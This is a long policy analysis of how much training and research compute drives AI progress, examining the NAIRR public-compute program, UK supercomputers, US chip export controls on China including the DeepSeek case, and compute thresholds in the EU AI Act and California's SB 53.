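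How people treat research compute can greatly change their conclusions. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that AI tools would also have given Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, and that counting this compute separately reduces AI's share to less than 50%. Greenblatt's exponents are only assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

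### The forecast that compute would become unaffordable

In January 2022, CSET predicted that algorithms would take over from compute as the main source of AI progress. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's observation that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or almost 12-fold a year. They calculated that if this trend continued at the cloud prices of the time, a single training run would cost more than a peak year of the Apollo program (about $450 billion in current money) by October 2024, and more than US annual GDP by June 2026. Even if compute prices halved every two years, training costs would still pass GDP by May 2027.

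Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, and it did. Staying on it would have required a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2021. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 still took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

They were much less successful at forecasting what would follow. They expected AI companies to move from "brute-force" methods to approaches designed for specific applications, and offered DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as a possible sign of the change. Instead, the leading companies kept building larger general-purpose models, and their compute continued to grow about fourfold a year. That rate amounts to 256-fold growth in four years, which is still fast, though far below the roughly 20,000-fold that the old trend implied.

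Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that American technology companies are building data centers on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. Lohn and Musser had used Apollo to show how implausible the cost of a single training run would soon become. The industry did reach that level of spending, but spread it across training many models, serving customers and running a huge number of experiments. Lohn and Musser's forecast could not have anticipated this because it covered only the cost of single training runs.

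Kaplan's judgment that algorithms have dominated gives some support to Lohn and Musser's advice to put talent first. But Lohn and Musser expected better algorithms to become more important as compute grew scarce, and at the frontier algorithms have improved while compute has grown. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most of their competitors, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those companies also employ many of the best researchers, so their success doesn't establish whether talent or compute mattered more. But it gives little reason to think that talented people could have made the same discoveries without large amounts of compute.

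## Public computing for researchers

Few academics will ever train a frontier model, so the case for giving them public compute depends mainly on whether a lack of compute holds back their own projects. The main American program is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing time, data and software. It has had many users since its pilot began in 2024, and so has a similar British program. Neither program has yet shown how much free compute changed what researchers worked on.

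### What the task force proposed

In 2020, Congress ordered a study of public computing for AI researchers, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office appointed 12 experts to conduct it. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to "resource providers," such as computing centers and companies, which would supply computers, data, software and training. Another $370 million would pay for running the system, and $30 million for outside evaluation.

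Gelles and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the proposal as staking $2.25 billion on the belief that access to compute is paramount to AI progress. The task force did reserve the largest awards for computing, but it expected only about 45% of a six-year computing award to go to equipment. Running a machine can cost 20% of its purchase price every year, or 120% over six years, so support staff, maintenance and electricity would take the rest. Even if the whole $2.25 billion had gone to computing centers, it would have bought only about $1 billion of hardware. The task force also wanted a more diverse group of researchers and more trustworthy AI, goals an official could support without thinking that compute drives progress at the frontier.

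The estimate of how much compute academics needed is easier to criticize. The task force started with one federal agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, adjusted it for "known oversubscription of about 125 percent," and concluded that about 19,000 users would have needed just over $1 billion, or about $9,000 per user per year. It then assumed that every federally funded AI researcher in the target groups would use NAIRR to some extent, and that the average one would need as much computing as a typical user of the existing machines. It also allowed for rapid growth in the field.

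Unlike existing supercomputer users, many AI researchers have not found a use for supercomputers. In CSET's survey, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute. The task force therefore probably overestimated how much compute the average AI researcher wanted at the time, though not necessarily how much they would have learned to use.

NAIRR's proposed six-year budget was small by the standards of frontier companies. Anthropic spent almost four times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If the task force was wrong about what academics needed, the mistake would have wasted some research money but hardly changed the pace of frontier AI.

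### From pilot to permanent program

President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot in October 2023, and it opened in January 2024, largely using machines the government already funded. CSET estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources were together about as fast as 5,000 H100s. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

AI projects could use the machines only part of the time. CSET put the total allocation at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, spread across many projects. The earlier example of a frontier training run needs 11 times as much.

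*National AI Researchers Have the Chance to Access San Diego Supercomputer Center* (Dillon, 2024) announced the 35 projects in the pilot's first round. The pilot grew quickly, and by mid-2026 it had reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes "tremendous demand." But NSF's September 2026 announcement gives the number of supported projects, not rejected applications, so it doesn't show how much demand went unmet.

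The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center. That is $7 million a year, while the task force had wanted about $60 million a year for the same job. The money covers operations and coordination, not research or new equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

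Money for the computers has to come from other budgets. NSF announced $100 million in August for regional hubs that will expand access to compute and data, and a large NSF computing facility at the University of Texas at Austin will also serve NAIRR users. NAIRR has survived, but its new funding looks modest compared with the task force's plan.

### What researchers wanted from the government

CSET asked survey respondents which of five kinds of government help they would find useful, and they could choose more than one. It also invited comments about a national AI research resource, and 85 respondents commented. A comment could cover several subjects.

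| Kind of help | Respondents who chose it | Written comments on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Grant funding | 325 | 25 |
| Compute | 268 | 38 |
| Data | 238 | 17 |
| Technical staff | 148 | 23 (on talent in general) |
| Guidelines, standards and frameworks | 124 | 27 |

At least half of respondents wanted the government to provide compute, so the survey supports some version of NAIRR. This seems to conflict with the finding that respondents lacked data and people more often than chips. To explain this, Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like flexible help. Compute is less flexible than a grant, which can pay for anything, but it can still be used for any calculation.

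Some of the 325 votes for grants probably came from respondents who wanted money to hire people. A professor could use a grant to hire a particular postdoc, but may have no interest in an engineer whom the government has picked. The low score for technical staff therefore doesn't show that respondents had little use for more people.

Most of the 38 comments on compute discussed how it could help, and many complained about the gap between universities and large technology companies. Eight respondents doubted that a compute-heavy approach would produce much progress, and five doubted that government machines would stay accessible and up to date. Several preferred grants because they thought the government was bad at predicting what researchers would need. One wanted taxes to fund "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware." Others wrote that foreign students struggle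 to continue their work in the United States after their PhDs, or that they themselves would need technical help to move to an unfamiliar machine. Those who gave advice on how to run a national resource most often asked that it be accessible and fair.

At most about a fifth of respondents wrote anything, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to. But the worry about aging hardware was reasonable. The Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5% of the pilot's initial computing capacity, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024, nine months after the pilot opened.

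### Who takes up an offer of free compute

Gelles and colleagues argue that giving compute to researchers in general could widen the gap between heavy and light users. The heaviest users, who worried most about running short, will probably be the most eager to apply and the most ready to use what they get. Researchers who have built their work around a few chips will mostly not apply. Most of the compute could then go to people who already had a lot, even if everyone had the same right to apply.

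The pilot's rules for Summit fit this prediction. Applicants had to propose projects that needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. The typical foundation-model project in the survey by Hao and colleagues used one to eight GPUs. Under Summit's rules, most of the pilot's initial capacity was therefore unavailable to ordinary projects.

Nobody seems to have published the shares of NAIRR's computing hours that went to previously heavy and light users, and those figures would settle the matter. A few teams could have used most of the hours, even though there are teams in all 50 states. It should be possible to calculate the shares, because CSET found the hours for each project on the pilot's website. Someone could match those projects to the hardware that the same teams reported in earlier papers.

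Even if the prediction is right, it's unclear how much harm would result. A researcher whose work would gain little from extra compute loses little when a colleague gets more, though she could lose something if reviewers came to expect larger experiments from everyone. The unfairness is more serious for a researcher who wanted to run large experiments but gave up because she couldn't get the chips. Her low use of compute was not really a free choice, and training and technical support might help her return to them.

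Academics who use a lot of compute are also closest to competing with companies. Helping them could narrow the gap between universities and industry while widening the gap among academics. The task force cared about both gaps, so it would have had to decide how much of each machine to reserve for small or first-time users.

### Spending on people instead

Musser accepted in The Hill that Congress might fund NAIRR, but thought it would be a mistake to buy a lot of hardware and repeat the language modeling that companies were already doing. He wanted support for neglected work such as AI safety, which he said didn't necessarily need much compute. One estimate he cited put AI safety at only 2% of AI research. NAIRR's budget was probably too small for it to copy the companies anyway, but his argument for spending on people rather than hardware deserves a closer look.

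The task force's $375 million a year for resource providers could instead have supported 3,750 doctoral students at a time, assuming for illustration that each costs $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads. With five-year degrees, about 750 would graduate each year. That would more than double the 442 new AI doctorates that the task force counted from North American computer science programs in 2020. But the first extra graduates would take five years to appear, and the students would need supervisors. The task force counted about 900 computer science professors who had published at least five AI papers since 2016, and each would have to take on about four more students.

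Musser's faster option was to raise the caps on skilled immigration, which he admitted was politically charged. Raising them would cost the government little, so Congress could also fund NAIRR.

Raising immigration caps might help CSET's respondents less than Musser suggests. The 52% who would spend a doubled budget on hiring first evidently lacked money for salaries, but may have had no trouble finding candidates. When Musser wrote, US universities were already exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, so raising that cap would mostly have helped companies. The limits on permanent residence affect both universities and companies, and loosening them might persuade more foreign graduates to stay. An official with a fixed research budget, however, would be choosing between free compute and grants, which were also the most popular choice in CSET's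 survey.

### Whether researchers would use more than they ask for

Supporters of public compute can reply that researchers have adapted to scarcity and would do more with extra compute than their stated wants suggest. Britain's experience gives this reply some support. The UK's AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 and attracted about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. Isambard-AI's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* that use exceeded his center's expectations and that "demand was pent up."

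The consultancy London Economics evaluated the two machines for the British government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects on them during the evaluation period. Capacity was sufficient at that stage, but the evaluators saw signs that it was starting to limit use as the government gave access to more users, especially startups.

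About a fifth of CSET's respondents would have spent extra money on compute first. A fifth of the 27,172 published researchers on CSET's list is about 5,400 people, more than enough to fill the 900 or so places that NAIRR's pilot had provided by mid-2026. The pilot could therefore have been popular even if everyone else had no use for it, so its rapid uptake doesn't show that the respondents misjudged their needs.

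Many users also come from outside the group that CSET surveyed. Isambard-AI's projects include work on dementia and dairy farming, and NAIRR is open to researchers in every scientific field. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that their survey may have missed people who use AI in other fields. A second British study, by the consultancy Technopolis, found that signs of AI use in research papers had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. The use of AI in other fields is a better argument for public compute than any argument about adaptation, since a historian with a million documents to process may have no access to a cluster.

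Usage figures can also mislead because people use more of something when it's free. Technopolis forecast that British demand for AI compute would grow about 30-fold, to 1.1 trillion H100-hours a year by 2031. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so meeting this demand with H100s would take up to about 88 gigawatts. The median LEAP expert expected 92 gigawatts for all the world's very large data centers in 2030. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the forecast still seems to reflect what users would like more than what anyone in Britain will pay for. Technopolis warned that its survey of users probably overrepresented people who already used the national machines.

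### How to tell whether public compute changes research

In the London Economics evaluation, about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The figure has no comparison group, and some of those users might have done the same work a few months later on a university cluster.

The NAIRR task force anticipated this problem. It recommended comparing results with what would have happened without NAIRR, and wanted evaluators to start measuring outcomes in the fourth year.

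A lottery would provide a good comparison. Programs with more good proposals than computing time have to reject some of them anyway. NSF could take 600 proposals that reviewers considered good enough and randomly give 200 compute, 200 a cash grant of the same value, and 200 neither. After three years, it could check what each team had worked on. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten percentage points between two groups.

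If most teams in the group with neither free compute nor cash had completed their projects using smaller models or borrowed machines, free compute would mainly have affected the speed and scale of the work. If most had switched to other subjects, free compute would have affected what researchers studied. The teams with cash would also show whether researchers really spend real money on people before chips.

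Even this experiment would miss the people who have adapted most to having little compute, since they wouldn't apply. NSF could avoid this problem by choosing university departments at random and promising their new doctoral students generous compute for their whole degrees, before the students pick a topic. If these students then chose compute-heavy topics much more often than students in other departments, surveys of established researchers would have understated how much compute matters to academic research.

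## Export controls on AI chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep Chinese companies behind American ones. The policy makes sense only if three assumptions hold. The first is that compute limits what a frontier company can do, and the heads of Chinese AI laboratories mostly agree with American officials about this. The second is that China can't replace the chips that the United States withholds. This is only partly true, because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and train on the outputs of American models. The third is that the resulting lead outweighs the drawbacks of the controls, which is hard to judge because nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be without them.

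### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered chips that could both calculate quickly and exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the H800, which does AI calculations as fast as an H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and sold it legally in China for about a year. A new BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the controls to the H800.

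The Biden administration went much further in its last days. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Feith, that decision apparently let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places like Malaysia and Singapore buy servers full of Blackwells, a newer and much faster generation of Nvidia chips. BIS insists that the subsidiaries needed a license all along, and in May 2026 it issued guidance that a requirement from November 2023 still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

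Policy on slightly weaker chips changed direction several times. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, allowed it in July, and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption against H200 licenses with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers won't wait longer for chips and that China will get at most half as many units as American customers do.

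In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule covering rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a license to supply chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

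Congress may tighten the controls again. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes a defense bill, published on December 8, that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips, and push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would also ban sales of Blackwells to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted on the bill. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

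BIS justified its January 2026 rule by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority." The November rule's stated aim was to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models," where SI stands for "super intelligence" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). One rule loosened the controls and the other tightened them, but both were based on the assumption that compute matters. BIS designed the January conditions partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's, which would be pointless if compute contributed little to AI progress.

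The two rules may also reflect different authors. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Officials seem to disagree mainly about how many chips the United States can safely sell, and much less about whether chips drive frontier AI.

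### What Chinese laboratories say they lack

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the best-known statement from a Chinese laboratory about the controls. He told Waves, part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He was speaking to a Chinese audience six months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, so he probably wasn't trying to influence American policy.

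Liang thought that Chinese companies were also behind in their methods. He estimated that the best of them needed twice as much compute as the best foreign companies because their model designs and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data, so they needed four times the compute to get the same result. Better methods could remove that disadvantage without any new chips, and he said that DeepSeek was working on it. He also said that the company's lasting value lay in its team. He might well have rated talent as extremely important in CSET's survey, even though he was short of chips rather than talent.

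DeepSeek's engineers made a similar complaint in their December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on its next generation of models.

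Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, and that it needed chips more for serving users than for training. By November, Tencent expected to spend less on equipment than it had planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Feith told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. That is a fair summary of Liang's view, but it doesn't distinguish between a company that can't train its next model and one that can't serve all its customers.

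Heads of Chinese AI laboratories have reasons to blame a chip shortage. Doing so lets them avoid blaming their own researchers, and they may hope that their government will pay for more compute. But Chinese buyers also take legal risks and presumably pay extra for smuggled chips, which they probably would not do if they had enough.

CSET's survey of American researchers offers little evidence about the effects of export controls. Most respondents were academics, few used much compute, and all of them worked in a market where anyone with enough money could buy chips. Even the survey's best question, how respondents would spend a doubled budget, would mislead here. If asked in 2024, Liang might have said "on people," because no budget would have let him legally buy the chips he wanted. An analyst would then have counted him among the researchers held back by a lack of talent.

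### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Much of the shock came from the reported cost of the final training run for V3, the model from which DeepSeek had built R1. According to DeepSeek's paper on V3, the run took 2.788 million H800-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per hour.

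Many people concluded the controls had failed. Some thought chips must matter less than officials believed, since DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had nearly caught up for a few million dollars. Others thought the controls had backfired, because the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become more efficient.

The number itself is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × rule gives:

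6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that total is about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. This is a third of the H100's peak, so a secret cluster isn't needed to explain the figures.

But the $5.6 million covers only DeepSeek V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's paper. If that run's share of development spending was about the same as at MiniMax and Z.ai (12 to 23%), developing V3 took roughly $25 million to $45 million of compute, which is still cheap.

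A bigger problem for the claim that export controls failed is that DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them to China. The 2022 rule had only made the connections between chips slower, and DeepSeek's engineers organized their calculations so that the slow connections delayed the work very little. Their success suggests that BIS had set its limits in the wrong place, and BIS had already tried to correct those limits 15 months before R1 came out. It doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without H800s.

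The argument that the controls backfired is harder to dismiss, since a shortage of chips probably pushed DeepSeek to economize. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them with far more chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the opposite in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost that was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei had a commercial interest in restricting a competitor, but his argument doesn't depend on his credibility. The estimate of sixfold yearly efficiency gains supports it, because at that rate the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3 to 4.5 in seven to ten months.

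Defenders of the controls also said the controls needed more time to work. This was reasonable in January 2025, because Chinese companies had stockpiled enough chips to last for years. But the same defense could excuse almost any result. If the controls only needed time, Chinese companies should have fallen clearly further behind by late 2026, as American companies filled their data centers with Blackwells that China could not legally buy. Public measurements show no clear sign of this. However, the controls leaked so badly during that time that this was hardly a fair test of a strict ban.

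R1 is therefore good evidence against the prediction that the 2022 rule would keep Chinese laboratories years behind, though it is poor evidence about what well-enforced controls would do.

### Where Chinese companies get their compute

Chinese factories can't yet come close to replacing the missing chips. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, around 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million the United States would produce.

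This comparison covers only production, however, and Chinese companies use many foreign-made chips. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median was about 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. That is more than Huawei's expected 2026 production, given that a B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic commonly used in training.

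If the estimate of China's other compute is right, smuggled chips could make up anywhere from 18% to 55% of China's total. That range is too wide to tell how well the controls are working or how much could be gained from better enforcement. In one large case, US prosecutors in March 2026 indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

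Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. An engineer in Beijing can run a program on a cluster in Malaysia or Virginia, and until November 2026 the rules largely did not cover this. The new rule limits customers from embargoed countries to a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, at one data center or a group of linked ones. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with, which gives about 15,800 for an H100.

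The frontier run in the earlier example would take almost four years on 760 H100s, so the limit is a serious obstacle to the largest training runs. But DeepSeek's final run for V3 would take only about five months. A company could also rent less than the limit at several unlinked data centers and run different experiments at each, so the rule may leave much research unaffected. BIS could lower the limit, but it would have to watch many more small customers.

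Finally, a company can copy models that others have used their compute to train. Feith says that Chinese laboratories distill American models at scale and without permission. Export controls on chips can't prevent this because no chip crosses a border.

### What a lag of a few months means

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. He calculated that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates a larger gap in cybersecurity.

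Both figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China with the United States. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon doesn't face export controls and has enormous data centers, so its lag must have some other cause. The figures also leave out any models that companies in either country have not released.

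Three months sounds so short that it might seem to prove that compute hardly matters. It doesn't, because frontier AI moves fast enough to turn a large disadvantage in compute into a short delay. Suppose that two companies have equally good methods, and that both increase their effective compute at the same steady rate. Then:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

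If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and a company with a tenth of its rival's compute is about nine months behind. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year instead, the same company is only seven and a half months behind, although it still has a tenth of the compute. At 24-fold growth, a lag of three months corresponds to about 2.2 times less effective compute, and a lag of six to seven months to about 5 to 6 times less.

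Amodei estimated DeepSeek-V3's lag at seven to ten months, and Raschka estimated Kimi's at three. The difference doesn't show that the controls stopped working in between, because Amodei and Raschka used different methods and faster progress alone could have shortened the lag.

Copying makes the lag even harder to interpret. A company that trains on the leading model's outputs will tend to stay a few months behind it, because it has to wait for each release. Its lag could stay about the same over a wide range of compute. The controls would then look useless until the company had too few chips to keep up or had to find the next advance by itself.

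We would also need to know what would have happened without the controls. A Chinese company that is three months behind might have caught up if it could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips freely, in which case the controls account for the three-month gap. Or it might have been just as far behind, because its rivals had better data or because it would have used the extra chips to serve customers.

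Countries need chips to run AI models as well as to develop them. A country with a model almost as good as the best one, but a tenth of the chips, can run far fewer copies of it. That limits how much software its companies can write with AI, how many experiments AI agents can run for its researchers, and how many computer networks its security services can probe at once. Lin's complaint was that serving customers and doing research compete for the same chips. Feith describes the H20 as useful for deploying AI on a large scale because its memory is fast. Controls on such chips could greatly limit how much a country uses AI without changing the benchmark gap, at least until the shortage began to slow research.

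The November rule might provide better evidence. Data centers that already supply Chinese customers with more than the permitted amount have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. If BIS refuses most of the applications, some Chinese laboratories will lose access to a known number of chips on a known date, while those that own their chips will lose little. Comparing how fast the two groups improve over the following year would show more about the effect of compute than the average gap between the countries does.

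### Whether the lead is worth the cost

Feith argues that the controls are working. He says that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, Chinese executives complain about shortages, and brokers go to great lengths to smuggle chips, and he calls these signs of "a policy that is biting." Shortages and smuggling are good evidence that Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, but not that the resulting U.S. lead is large. Every smuggled chip also makes that lead smaller.

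The most serious argument against the controls is that they help China's own chip industry. A Chinese laboratory that could buy Blackwells would have little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software. Without Blackwells, it becomes a paying Huawei customer whose engineers help Huawei fix its problems. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules. China would therefore have tried anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder.

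His stronger point is that Huawei can't easily turn more customers and money into more good chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which the United States and the Netherlands have kept out of China since 2019. If he's right, controls on equipment matter more in the long run than controls on chips. But Chinese factories still buy enormous amounts of other chipmaking equipment, including from Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

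China's government may not want all the chips it could have. By April 2026, four months after the United States approved sales of H200s, it had let none in. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing want to force laboratories to use Huawei's chips, or that the laboratories already have better chips through smuggling and rented data centers. If the first explanation is right, Beijing is accepting slower AI progress now to gain an independent chip supply later, and permission to sell H200s would not help Chinese laboratories much or keep China dependent on Nvidia.

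The controls also have more ordinary drawbacks. Nvidia and its suppliers lose sales, buyers in the five newly added countries need licenses because some chips might go elsewhere, and BIS has to police a market where rented chips are as useful as smuggled ones. China can retaliate as well. According to Feith, after Beijing threatened retaliation, the Trump administration shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China also objected to the chip measures Congress is considering.

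Suppose better enforcement stopped all smuggling and left a typical Chinese laboratory with a third less research compute. Under Greenblatt's model of how research compute affects software progress, the laboratory's progress would slow by about 17%. That would be a substantial effect for a policy to have on a foreign company, but much smaller than one would expect if compute were all that mattered. The model is rough and ignores copying, so the real effect could easily be half or twice as large.

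Whether 17% justifies the downsides of export controls depends largely on when the lead matters. Someone who expects the most dangerous or valuable AI systems within two or three years should care a great deal about China's compute now, and much less about whether Huawei is a strong competitor by 2035. Someone who expects the contest to last for decades might reasonably choose the opposite, and the two could still agree about how much compute contributes to AI progress.

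## Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate

Some laws place duties on AI developers only when a model took more than a set amount of compute to train. The case for these thresholds depends less on compute being important to AI progress than the case for export controls does. Thresholds can work even if algorithms or talent contribute more to progress, as long as models trained with little compute are rarely dangerous. That assumption was fairly safe in 2023 but has become less so. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California's law. A lower threshold would bring more of them under the law, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the law's best-known failure, which came mainly from how the law defines an incident.

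### A filter that works before a model exists

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network takes skilled people and a lot of time, and it can't start until the model exists. Regulators therefore need an easy way to decide which models to test. Compute is convenient because developers have to plan it in advance. Once a developer has chosen the number of parameters and the amount of training text, the 6 × rule gives the approximate FLOP for the first stage of training.

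A compute threshold will sometimes cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. How much these mistakes matter depends on how the law treats the models it covers. Covering a harmless model wastes a few days of someone's time if the law only requires a short report, but it could ruin a small company if the law can delay the model's release.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the definition of "frontier model" every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to find out, and whether outsiders can check. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third unless inspectors can see a company's records, because outsiders' estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of 10, the gap between the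 European and Californian thresholds.

### The thresholds in force

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
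| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers publish a report when they release the model, and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 also requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such frameworks share many features, including incident reporting, but differ in the size of the models they cover.

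The frontier model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is well above the European threshold but only 36% of California's. In Europe, its developer would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk. In California, the developer could release the model without the report required above the threshold, and the law would not count it as a frontier developer unless it had trained, or started training, another model above that threshold.

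The European threshold is also less firm than California's, because it only creates a presumption. A developer can try to convince the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't qualify, however dangerous it is.

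California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this criticism in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. He may have minded the threshold less because SB 53 mainly requires transparency, while SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties.

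### What the laws count

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training a model in stages. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 doesn't mention this, so a developer in California could use a very large model to generate training data for a small one and count only the small one's training.

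Compute used for experiments doesn't count toward the threshold in either place, although experiments use most of a frontier company's research compute. Two models with identical final training runs therefore fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one took far more research to develop.

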